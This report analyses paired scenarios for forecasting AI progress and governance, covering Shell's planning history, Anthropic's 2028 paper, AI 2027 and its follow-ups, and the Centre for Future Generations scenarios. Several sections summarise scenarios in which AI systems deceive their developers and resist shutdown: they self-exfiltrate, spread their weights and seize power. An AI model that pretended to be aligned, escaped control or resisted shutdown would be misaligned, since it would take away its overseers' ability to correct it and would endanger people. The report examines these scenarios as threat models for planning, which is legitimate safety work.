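# Paired scenarios for forecasting AI capability milestones and governance responses

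## What scenarios are and how they differ from forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of how a future could come about, which its writers present as plausible but not necessarily likely. Military planners adopted scenarios during the Cold War, oil companies followed, and governments now use them for subjects such as public health and the future of Asia. More recently, researchers and policy analysts have written scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) to explore what AI systems may be able to do by a certain date and how governments and companies might react. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes one path from the AI systems of that spring, through rapid gains in capability, to the automation of AI research.

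A forecast is a checkable statement about the future that carries a probability or a date. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world's best player in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats this as an exception in a field where most predictions have done poorly. A scenario often contains dated events that a reader can treat individually as forecasts, but it also includes the causal story that connects them.

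Scholars do not use the word "scenario" consistently. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) traces complaints about the confusion back to 1991 and finds later writers still repeating them. Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, defines scenarios as "descriptions of plausible alternative futures," a definition that fits most AI work.

### Terms for describing an AI scenario

A driver is a factor that shapes how a scenario turns out. When a driver is both important and hard to predict, planners call it a critical uncertainty. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues give an example in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. In early 2025, planners at the British insurer Unum built scenarios around two drivers: whether AI would mainly displace jobs or create new high-skilled ones, and how far the government would intervene, especially in the labor market.

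The scenario horizon is the date at which a scenario ends. Unum chose 2040, ten years past the end of the strategy it was testing, because the planners wanted participants to think beyond that strategy.

A capability milestone is a stated level of AI performance that people can observe being reached. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), suggests the milestone of AI systems completing software engineering projects of several weeks on their own. A governance response is what governments, companies or international bodies do about AI within a scenario or because of it. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted frameworks that tie stronger safety measures to specific dangerous capabilities. In a scenario, such a framework can work, fail or come too late.

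### From war planning to government foresight

Most accounts of scenario planning start with Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at RAND. SRI's *Scenario planning* also credits him, and lists SRI, a research institute, among the first to formalize the technique for businesses and governments. Kahn's best-known book, *On Thermonuclear War*, contained a series of hypothetical wars. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, he estimated their casualties and described how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterward.

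Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* explains the reasoning behind the method. It describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events, told in some detail, that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Writing one forces analysts to deal with details they could skip in an abstract discussion. It also gives them a feel for the branching points where a critical choice changes the course of events, and it provides artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. The text states that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device." A companion piece, Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, distinguishes two ways to start. An analyst can extrapolate from present tendencies, or can choose a future worth reaching or avoiding and work out what might lead to it.

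Royal Dutch Shell turned the method into a corporate planning tool. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, describes how the Shell planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland took part in a 1967 exercise at Hudson about the year 2000. The exercise produced essentially two worlds. The "standard" world had free trade and steady growth, while the "world of internal contradictions" had protectionism and heavy government direction. Shell adapted both, and in its version of the second, the big oil companies declined and died under regulation. Pairing opposed futures is therefore about as old as corporate scenario planning.

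Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes an early trial in France that combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalize its oil market or keep it as it was. Managers could not use the four resulting scenarios, because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting advice. Wack's remedy was to separate what was uncertain from what he called predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, floods will reach the cities downstream within days. Similarly, a data center now under construction will very probably add computing power for AI, but nobody can be sure what developers will do with it.

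By September 1972, Wack's team had concluded that an oil supply disruption was coming, and presented scenarios to Shell's top management that placed it in 1975. It came in the fall of 1973. As a forecast, the work correctly anticipated a disruption but got the date wrong by about two years. How much it changed what Shell did is harder to establish. Wack claims that the exercise prepared management for the event, though not for its timing, but concedes that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers had acted on it. *Ghost in a Shell* is more skeptical, and describes a legend that Wack's articles and his disciples helped to build. Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction.

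National planning commissions and international organizations such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted the technique in the same period. Current government guides still draw on Shell's approach. Policy Horizons Canada notes that many methods are variations on a Shell design that uses two critical uncertainties as the axes of a grid, although its own staff usually start from four stock storylines such as "incremental decline" and "transformation." RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, tells its analysts to rank driving forces by importance and uncertainty and to build scenarios from those that score high on both.

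### Risk and deep uncertainty

All of these planners were trying to deal with deep uncertainty, where people have no agreed basis for probabilities and may dispute even the range of possible outcomes. Under risk, by contrast, people can estimate probabilities, usually because they have many comparable cases. An insurer, for example, knows roughly how many houses will burn this year, though not which ones.

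Shell's managers experienced this difference when they received the company's first scenarios. They were used to deciding whether to spend $5 million or $50 million on an exploratory well without knowing what was underground. Wack explains that they could do this because they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures and familiar ways of spreading the risk. He calls drilling a "true uncertainty," but those aids bring it much closer to what this report calls risk. The first scenarios offered nothing comparable, so even managers experienced in such gambles asked what they were supposed to do.

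This second problem is considerable in AI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organizations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger. They sort expert opinion into three camps. Some experts expect that applying more computing power and data to current designs will soon produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the review defines roughly as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Others think AGI needs new ideas and may take decades. A third group doubts that even very capable systems would transform the economy quickly. The camps disagree about how the world works, and averaging their dates would hide that. Analysts can also disagree about values, which RIVM calls normative uncertainty. For example, two analysts can expect the same AI systems by 2030 and differ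 over whether that is a good outcome.

Still, not everything about AI is subject to deep uncertainty. Spending on chips and the growth of computing power have followed fairly regular trends, and a scenario writer who ignores them loses useful information.

### Why scenario builders avoid probabilities, and why forecasters object

Ramirez and colleagues give the standard reason for leaving probabilities out of scenarios, which is that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. They hold that a scenario should be plausible and that its builders should not try to estimate its likelihood. Another reason is that planners who see odds tend to prepare for the most likely case, which is usually a continuation of the present. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right. They work while the world stays much the same, then fail at the major shifts, when a company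 most needs them. In his example, from the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

Forecasters can fairly reply that people can at least tell when a forecast was wrong. Gruetzemacher and colleagues divide forecasting techniques into statistical and judgmental ones, and treat scenario analysis as an auxiliary that belongs to neither class. They also want a forecast's target to be specific enough that anyone can tell whether it came true. A scenario without probabilities does not meet that standard. If its events never happen, the writers can answer that they claimed only plausibility, and Hudson Institute comes close to this defense when it directs such criticism at particular scenarios rather than at the method. An agency that can afford only one of two preparations also needs some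 idea of the odds, which such a scenario does not give. The complaint is not new, even among defense analysts. Builder (1983), in *Toward a Calculus of Scenarios*, wanted a shared set of rules by which the defender and the critic of a military scenario could argue about its omissions and inconsistencies.

Shell did not follow the doctrine strictly. Wack regarded one family of the 1972 scenarios as the most likely outcome, and he used probabilities to discredit a rival story in which oil stayed abundant. That story required every oil province to yield the reserves it needed at once, and Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance of doing so. If there were three provinces with independent chances, the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Refusing to give probabilities therefore seems easier to defend for a whole story, which has no comparable cases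 to estimate from, than for the individual events in it.

Sarma and colleagues recommend a middle way for AGI, which is to use forecasts to structure scenarios and then plan for those that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Defense planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also criticize forecasts on the grounds that an official cannot learn from a 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change that figure. Their position is sensible, but it does not fully escape the objection. Planners cannot prepare for every low-probability contingency, and choosing among them involves rough probability judgments, whether or not planners write them down.

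### The quantitative inputs

AI scenarios draw on four main kinds of numbers, all of which Sarma and colleagues assess. (Language models drafted most of that review's prose, with researchers directing and checking it, so it is more useful as a map of the field than as independent evidence.)

Expert surveys ask AI researchers for the probability or the date of some milestone. The respondents know the technology, and repeating the questions over several years shows how opinion changes. But nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, and people who choose to work on AI may be more optimistic about it than others. Wording also has a large effect. In a 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 69 years earlier than the median for the full automation of labor, although the two milestones sound similar.

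Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect predictions from many people and reward accuracy through scores or a market. Their forecasts respond to news faster than annual surveys and have a good record on well-specified, short-term questions. Questions that will not resolve for decades are much harder, because bettors do not want to tie up their money and a rich participant can move a thin market. Platforms also have to define "AGI" by criteria that someone can verify. This makes the target narrower and probably easier to reach, which alone may make platform dates earlier than survey dates.

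Compute models estimate when developers will have enough computing power to match some anchor, typically an estimate of the human brain's computation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* is the most influential. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Building these models requires stating assumptions explicitly, which is useful, but the results depend heavily on those assumptions. For example, estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. If available computing power multiplies by *g* each year, raising the anchor tenfold delays the result by log 10 / log *g* years, which is about 1.4 years when *g* is 5 and 5.7 years when *g* is 1.5. An error of several orders of magnitude can therefore move the estimated date by decades if growth is slow. Also, no one has shown that matching the brain's computation would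 produce AGI.

In trend extrapolation, the simplest of the four methods, forecasters measure something over several years and extend the line. Russell and Norvig's chess forecast worked this way. Research groups such as Epoch AI now track training compute and test scores, and when several independent trends agree, confidence in each rises. Because the method assumes that past trends will continue, it cannot anticipate a breakthrough or a plateau. Test scores can also mislead, because developers may train their systems to do well on a test without improving the ability it was meant to measure.

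### Task horizon and scenario horizon

One of these trends concerns what METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organization that evaluates AI systems, calls a "time horizon." This report uses "task horizon" instead, to avoid confusion with the end date of a scenario. A task horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes on its own at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, for example, was nearly five hours.

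The model may have worked for much less time than the five-hour figure suggests. At a 50% success rate, it also fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it can't be trusted with every five-hour job, and requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter task horizon. The measure also depends on which tasks METR includes, and performance on a long software task is a poor guide to performance on other kinds of work, such as running a negotiation.

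The scenario horizon is the calendar date at which a scenario ends. A scenario with a horizon of 2030 might include, as a capability milestone, AI systems reaching a task horizon of one month in 2028. The analyst chooses the 2030 end date, whereas the one-month task horizon is a claim about AI systems that METR or someone else could test.

An analyst comparing two AI scenarios needs to work out what the contrast can show that a single scenario or forecast cannot, how to choose the scenarios' end date and the drivers that separate them, and whether the comparison remains useful if AI capability suddenly jumps.

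## What makes two scenarios a pair

Two scenarios written for comparison can show how much a new law or a better training method would change the outcome. A single scenario can show that a certain future is plausible, but it gives the reader nothing to compare that future with. "Paired scenarios" is a descriptive label for such work, not the name of an established school of planning.

Two scenarios form a pair when they start from the same situation, end at the same date, and differ in one or more named drivers while the writers hold the other drivers fixed. The first two conditions are easy to overlook. If one scenario starts with China two years behind the United States and the other starts with the two countries level, their outcomes may differ because of their starting points. If one scenario runs to 2035 and the other stops in 2030, the longer one has five more years in which something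 can go wrong.

The third condition allows the consequences of the named drivers to differ. Suppose two scenarios for 2030 differ in whether the US government licenses large training runs. They may end with different levels of unemployment if the writers explain how licensing led to the difference. But if only one includes a recession that licensing did not cause, the recession is a second driver, and the writers should either name it or put it in both.

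By this standard, the two scenarios that Shell's planners brought back from the Hudson Institute in 1967 were a loose pair, because they differed in trade, growth and the role of government. Such a contrast may help managers imagine an unfamiliar future, but they can't use it to work out which of the changes mattered.

### Four kinds of pair

For a policy analyst, the most useful pair usually keeps the technology the same and changes the policy. For example, AI systems might reach the same capability milestone in 2028 in both scenarios, while the government requires outside testing before release in only one. Officials control policy, so they can act on what the comparison shows.

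Some writers instead tell one history up to a branch point and then give it two endings, as in *AI 2027*. Both endings start from the same conditions, and readers only have to learn one set of characters and events. However, the branch point can be an accident or a technical discovery as easily as a government decision, so readers cannot always learn much about policy from these pairs.

A pair can also hold AI capability fixed and vary what happens to society. One example is the two endings of the "Big AI" scenario in *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. In this scenario, a few dominant companies deploy capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. In one ending, digital workers drive growth at the expense of labor and ethics. In the other, the companies become so powerful that even governments can't challenge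 them. Capability is not quite equal in the two, since CFG gives the second ending somewhat lower scores on AI research tasks.

The last kind of pair matches a scenario about technology with a scenario about society. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024), a preprint, argues for this pairing with a thought experiment about the atomic bomb. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, near the end of World War II and shortly before the Cold War. If the same discoveries had come in the early 1930s, the bomb would have arrived during the Great Depression, with Hitler rearming Germany and Japan expanding into China. Nobody knows what would have followed, but it would probably have been very different from the Cold War.

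Virmajoki and Laakkonen therefore recommend writing several scenarios for AI and a separate set for the "context" in which people will use it, which can be anything from a small group to the whole world. The analyst then "injects" the AI scenarios into the contexts. Their example is software that groups related research papers to suggest collaborations between fields that use different vocabulary. The software could be valuable at a university that is trying to break down the barriers between departments, but even a very good version would achieve little at one that resists change.

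An AI scenario and a society scenario can both come true at once, so they are not alternatives to each other. To compare alternatives, the analyst has to put the same AI scenario into two different societies, or two AI scenarios into the same society. A weakness of this method is that the chosen society might not have produced the chosen technology, so an analyst who writes the two sets of scenarios separately has to go back and check. In the atomic case, fear of a German weapon prompted Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which led to the Manhattan Project, so a peaceful 1940s might not have produced the bomb.

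### Why changing two drivers at once misleads

An invented example shows what goes wrong when writers change more than one driver. Suppose an analyst can express all the losses from AI up to 2030 as a single number, covering accidents, misuse and the benefits people miss when rules delay a useful product. The losses depend on how fast AI progresses and how strict the rules are.

| | Light rules | Strict rules |
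|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 10 | 20 |
| Fast progress | 90 | 50 |

In the table, strict rules reduce losses by 40, from 90 to 50, if progress is fast. If progress is slow, they increase losses from 10 to 20, because the rules cause larger losses than they prevent. A writer who wants a vivid contrast might choose fast progress with light rules for the bad scenario and slow progress with strict rules for the good one. The losses are then 90 and 20, but the gap of 70 doesn't measure the effect of strict rules, because the speed of progress also differs.

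The gap of 70 can't be divided cleanly between policy and speed, because the split depends on which one the analyst changes first. Starting from the bad scenario, tightening the rules reduces the loss by 40, and then slowing progress reduces it by another 30. If the analyst slows progress first, the loss falls by 80, and then tightening the rules raises it by 10. The total reduction is 70 either way, but the effect attributed to policy changes from a reduction of 40 to an increase of 10. A writer who disliked regulation could also compare the opposite corners. The loss is 10 with slow progress and light rules and 50 with fast progress and strict rules, so strict rules would appear harmful.

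To find the effect of policy, the analyst needs to compare cells in the same row, preferably in both rows. The full table then shows that the decision depends on *p*, the probability of fast progress. Strict rules save 40*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above 20%. An official who has seen only two diagonally opposite cells can't calculate this threshold.

If strict rules cause the slow progress, however, then speed is a consequence of policy rather than a separate driver, and 70 is the right answer after all. The writers then have to argue that the rules would have this effect.

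Some AI scenario writers are aware of the problem. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to its *AI 2027*, keeps the original dates, even though 2027 was not the group's median forecast, because changing too many variables "would muddy the analysis." Opposite corners are still useful for testing whether a plan survives in very different conditions, since a company can check its strategy against both worlds without knowing what caused the difference between them.

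### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, comes fairly close to the definition. It presents two scenarios for competition between the United States and China, both starting from the situation in May 2026 and ending in 2028. Both assume that "transformative AI" will have arrived by then, which Anthropic associates with a "country of geniuses in a data center." Among other similarities, Chinese manufacturers can't make enough advanced chips to match American supply in either scenario.

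The two scenarios differ mainly in US policy, in three areas. The first is export controls on chips, which Chinese companies currently get around by smuggling chips or renting them in foreign data centers. The second is distillation, in which a lab trains its own model to similar ability on large numbers of answers from a rival's model, collected in this case through fraudulent accounts. The third is how quickly democracies adopt AI at home and sell it abroad.

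In the first scenario, policymakers tighten the controls, disrupt distillation and speed up adoption. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match the 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI. In the second, policymakers loosen the controls or fail to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Huawei and Alibaba data centers run cheap Chinese models in much of the world, and Chinese military hackers have gained further access to foreign infrastructure.

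Because these policies change together, a reader can't tell whether tighter chip controls would be enough without action on distillation. Anthropic notes that the two interact, because a lab needs a certain amount of computing power to distill a model effectively. The scenarios also differ in how well China adopts AI. In the second, Beijing's campaign for domestic adoption has succeeded, which helps China get more out of slightly weaker models, whereas the first leaves the campaign's outcome open. Anthropic thinks better adoption could outweigh a deficit in model quality, so adoption could account for a good part of the difference between the scenarios.

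The second scenario is also closer to the present than its tone suggests. Anthropic estimates that American models are already only "at least several months" ahead. As far as the gap between models is concerned, then, the paper mostly contrasts a large improvement with something like the current position. (Its introduction goes further and has Chinese firms "even overtaking America," but the detailed scenario does not.)

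Two other combinations are missing. The United States could tighten its controls and China could catch up anyway, through better algorithms or domestic chips, or the United States could leave the loopholes open and Chinese labs could still fall behind for lack of computing power. The second case is hard to dismiss because Anthropic's paper itself cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues against the first case on the grounds that Beijing was subsidizing its chip industry long before the controls, with little success, and that labs need computing power to discover better algorithms. These arguments are reasonable, but they appear outside the scenarios. Within the scenarios, almost every benefit follows from the recommended policy, which has no visible drawbacks.

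Anthropic is open about its purpose and follows the scenarios with a list of measures it supports to "ensure we land in scenario one." It also competes with the Chinese labs that those measures would restrict. These facts don't make the comparison wrong, but the pair is more useful as an illustration of Anthropic's argument than as a test of it.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, including the idea that there are only two scenarios. He thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian repression becoming entrenched worldwide. He also doubts that the American and Chinese AI industries are as separate as the scenarios require. For example, the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI.

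Ding's most useful objection concerns how fast institutions put AI to use, which Anthropic holds fixed. Anthropic expects a military to field new AI capabilities in weeks, while Ding's research on earlier technologies such as electricity suggests decades. If he is right, export controls look worse, because over ten years or more they can push China toward an independent chip industry, while their benefits arrive too early to matter much. As in the loss table, the value of the policy depends on speed. A commenter on Ding's post replied that Ding does not take seriously the prospect of AI improving massively in a short time. The complaint is fair, since Ding spends only a paragraph on the possibility that AI could differ from past technologies. But it is a reason to write scenarios with both fast and slow adoption, which Anthropic did not do.

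Other reactions were about timing. ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) observed that the paper came out while President Trump was visiting China, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called the timing "no coincidence." *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, complained that Anthropic had recommended tougher measures at a moment for dialogue. Anthropic says that it supports dialogue on AI safety and that talks will go best when the United States has a large lead. Ding is not convinced that a large lead produces safer outcomes, and he expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation. Again, the pair can't resolve this disagreement, because neither scenario includes a safety agreement between countries with roughly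 equal AI.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The two scenarios in *AI 2027* share a long history. A fictional American company called OpenBrain sets out to build AI systems that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 has made the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster, and by January 2027 Agent-2 can triple the pace. China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, merges its leading researchers into one national effort and plans to steal OpenBrain's models. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task. *AI 2027* describes the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it could extend existing trends. It also says the progress described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

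The story divides when OpenBrain finds evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the race ending, the company keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing its lead over China, and humanity eventually dies out. In the slowdown ending, it shuts Agent-4 down. TBPN Digest's *ai 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) summarizes the rest of the slowdown ending. The US government centralizes computing power and brings outside researchers into OpenBrain. The company switches to models whose written reasoning humans can check, and eventually builds a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. China's superintelligence is weaker and misaligned, and the United States gives it resources in space in exchange for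 its cooperation.

The writers would not choose this second ending either. *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, describes the predictions of *AI 2027* as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

The two endings also have different purposes. The writers say their goal was predictive accuracy and they were not recommending anything. They wrote the story one period at a time, without a particular conclusion in mind, and this produced the race ending. They then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from "roughly the same premises." The race ending is therefore closer to a best guess, and readers should not treat the two as equally likely.

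The two endings of *AI 2027* may not isolate the effect of OpenBrain's decision about Agent-4. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, calls the race ending the only realistic path in the work and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. If the essay is right, the endings also differ in how hard it is to build a superintelligence that does what its developers want. OpenBrain's decision can give researchers more time to work on that problem, but it can't make the problem easier. A stricter pair would assume the same difficulty in both endings and show whether the extra months were enough.

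Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer, has since conceded a similar flaw in the slowdown ending, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to shut it down. He now thinks it would probably find some way to resist. If it succeeded, the decision to stop would be much less valuable than the original pair suggests.

### A variant with competing companies

The 2026 follow-up on competing AIs changes two "independent variables" from the original scenario. OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind it, whereas its competitors in the original were three to nine months behind, and Agent-4 now fights back.

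In the new story, Agent-4 realizes that its developers may shut it down and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. A leaked memo about its misalignment causes a public outcry, and the President eventually orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. Agent-4 then spreads its weights, the model's numerical parameters, across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments. After an Iranian drone strike on a data center and threats of nuclear war, the leading AI systems negotiate a settlement. Humans keep Earth but lose three-quarters of space to the two misaligned AIs, and a treaty temporarily shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

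AI Futures Project attributes most of the divergence from *AI 2027* to the two named changes, but the scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. These minor changes make it harder to tell what caused the outcome. For example, the government in the story merges the American companies and devotes 20% of the country's AI computing power to making AI safe. Competition could explain this, since rival companies release powerful products early and one of those products kills four hospital patients, which alarms the public. But a more competent government might have done the same with a single leading company. The scenario's main author also says that one company succeeds at alignment partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, so the beliefs behind the two works differ too.

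Separating the effect of competition from the effect of resistance would take two more stories, one with close rivals and a compliant Agent-4, and one with a single leader and an Agent-4 that resists. Narratives of this length take a lot of work, which is probably why nobody writes all four. The follow-up is still valuable for finding new possibilities. Kokotajlo says he had not carefully considered what two misaligned AIs might do if they decided to cooperate, and comparing existing scenarios would not have led him to the question.

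### *AI 2040* and the effect of a deal

In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026), in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They make all AI research public, check each other's compliance and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In the scenario, these measures delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim is to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

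The speed of progress differs greatly between the two cases, but this does not break the third condition. The agreement is the named driver and the delay is its intended effect, so the case falls under the exception to the loss table. The comparison is therefore only as good as the argument that the agreement would hold. The group's main reason for writing a scenario is that it believes most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed, and that writers rarely apply this test to their own proposals.

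*AI 2040* recommends a plan rather than forecasting that governments will adopt it. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls *AI 2040* a "wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). AI Futures Project says that only the plan's adoption is a recommendation, while the effects that follow are predictions. In the group's economic model, for example, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s despite the limits on AI. These predictions are conditional, so nobody will be able to check them unless governments adopt something like the plan.

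A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the story depends on unstated political assumptions. American leaders must accept by 2028 that superintelligence is a serious prospect and connect it with their policy toward China, and the story leaves out the possibility that Washington takes over the AI companies. If a deal becomes likely only after politicians have changed their minds, then political opinion is another driver, and a fair comparison would assume politicians with the same views in the scenario without a deal.

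The proper comparison for *AI 2040* is with its writers' four alternatives to Plan A, called Plans B, C, D and S, which cover the main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence or fail to respond. *AI 2027* is a weaker match, although its writers and style are largely the same, because the two scenarios' timelines differ by about three years for reasons unrelated to policy. *AI 2027* starts in 2025 and has AI overtaking humans during 2027, while *AI 2040* assumes that this would take until 2030 even without a deal.

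### Two endings for each of five scenarios

CFG, the European think tank, applied the two-ending design more widely. It wrote five core scenarios and gave each two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. CFG chose these drivers from a longer list, as the UK government did for its own AI scenarios. Where two stories had similar early years, CFG used the same text for both until an event distinguished them. It considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it.

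The scenario "Plateau" has two endings, which depend on a technical result. By early 2027 progress has slowed, and the company FrontierAI bets on one last training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In the first ending, "A bright winter," the run brings only modest gains. AI stocks crash, but people have time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary and widely available tool. In the second, "Decentralised mayhem," the run succeeds. Four months later another company releases a comparable model whose weights anyone can download. By December 2027 a research collective has removed its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Governments eventually ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times the amount used to train GPT-4.

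No government controls the result of a training run, so this pair shows how a technical surprise affects a world with a given set of policies. It also shows when those policies matter. Governments in the second ending could restrict open models before anyone breaks the safeguards, but they decline because public services and hospitals have come to depend on these models. To measure the effect of that choice, an analyst would have to write a third ending in which the training run succeeds and governments act in time.

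"Take-off" has two endings, which differ in whether the AI systems are only pretending to act in people's interest, something nobody in the story can see. By 2030 AI systems run entire organizations and humans mostly approve what they recommend. In "The cognitive revolution" the systems continue to act broadly in people's interest, and by 2032 most countries pay a universal basic income. In "Loss of control" most of the advanced systems had been pretending all along. Early in 2032 drones assassinate dozens of leaders within a day, and the AI systems build a common successor that confines humans to a few protected zones. The endings have slightly different dates, and the second has an epilogue that continues to 2196, when 220 million people remain.

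The branch point in "Take-off" is therefore a hidden fact about the systems, not an event. A government in 2029 would see much the same evidence in both scenarios because the company's tools for detecting deception are unreliable. By the time the difference becomes visible, it is too late to respond. The practical lesson comes from the history the two scenarios share, in which companies have cut back on safety testing to stay ahead. A pair that differed in how much testing companies did in 2027 would be more useful to an official than one in which the difference is a matter of luck.

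The two endings of "Arms Race" came from a disagreement among experts. CFG at first assumed that competition between the United States and China over AI would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the countries might instead act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry between blocs. CFG thought the two outcomes called for different policies, so it wrote both. This seems better than averaging the two views, because no expert expected an outcome in between.

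### Baseline and policy scenarios in climate research

Climate researchers use a stricter form of comparison. CFG based its own work partly on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it says combine narratives about the world with carefully modeled baselines. Each pathway describes how factors such as population, income and technology might develop. Modelers first run it without new climate policy to get a baseline scenario, then run it again with policies strong enough to keep warming below some limit. Because both runs use the same assumptions, researchers can attribute the difference in emissions to policy, at least within the model.

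They also repeat the exercise for several pathways, which corresponds to filling in every row of the loss table. This matters because the same target is harder to reach in a world with a growing population and cheap coal than in one with slow population growth and cheap solar power.

AI scenario writers can't copy this design completely. Climate models rest on well-understood physics and decades of economic data, and other teams can run the same assumptions through their own models. Nobody has an equivalent model for predicting how computing power and regulation affect accidents or shifts in national power, so in a narrative pair the same people invent both the policy and its effects. CFG provides figures for training computation and the automation of AI research in each scenario, and advises readers to compare the trends rather than rely on single numbers. But it derived those figures largely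 from the stories, so they describe the contrast between the scenarios without testing it.

Climate research also has a counterpart to *AI 2040*, the International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050*, which the group cites as a precedent. It is a roadmap that starts from a goal and sets out what governments would have to do to reach it. The energy roadmap, though, can be compared with baselines, because the agency regularly publishes projections based on governments' existing policies.

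AI scenario writers could adopt the baseline without the model. Anthropic's second scenario combines a failure to close loopholes with a loosening of existing export controls, so it doesn't show what would happen if policy stayed the same. A third scenario that kept American policy as it stood in May 2026 would separate the benefit of tightening the controls from the harm of relaxing them.

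## Choosing the drivers and cutting down the combinations

Writers need a short list of drivers before they can hold some fixed and vary others. A few workshops on the future of AI can produce 25 or 30 candidates, from chip supply to public trust. Planners usually rank these by importance and uncertainty, as RIVM advises, and build the scenarios from the critical uncertainties, which rank high on both. They put important but fairly predictable drivers in the background of every scenario, as Wack did with his predetermined elements, and drop uncertain drivers that make little difference.

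Earlier research on advanced AI did some of this groundwork. Ross Gruetzemacher proposed scenario mapping, in which experts chart the developments that could lead to advanced AI and the paths between them. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine which governance options would work, such as how soon advanced AI arrives. These maps and lists help an analyst avoid overlooking something, but the analyst still has to decide which combinations to write up.

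### The two-by-two grid

Many planners keep only the top two critical uncertainties, give each two outcomes and cross them, which produces four scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) does this for the job market in 2030, crossing how far AI advances with how well the workforce develops the skills to go with it. The Forum drew on corporate strategy officers and other experts in its networks and wrote the scenarios for companies planning their strategy and investments.

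Like the loss table, a full grid lets a reader ask what a better-prepared workforce would change at a given level of AI. Four scenarios are also few enough for people in a workshop to remember.

However, everything outside the two axes has to stay the same in all four cells or follow from the axes. If AI advances quickly and workers are well prepared, dozens of companies might sell the technology cheaply, or two foreign companies might own it and keep most of the profit. Both outcomes belong in the same cell, though a finance minister would care a great deal about the difference. The two axes also leave out whether the AI systems are safe and whether governments cooperate.

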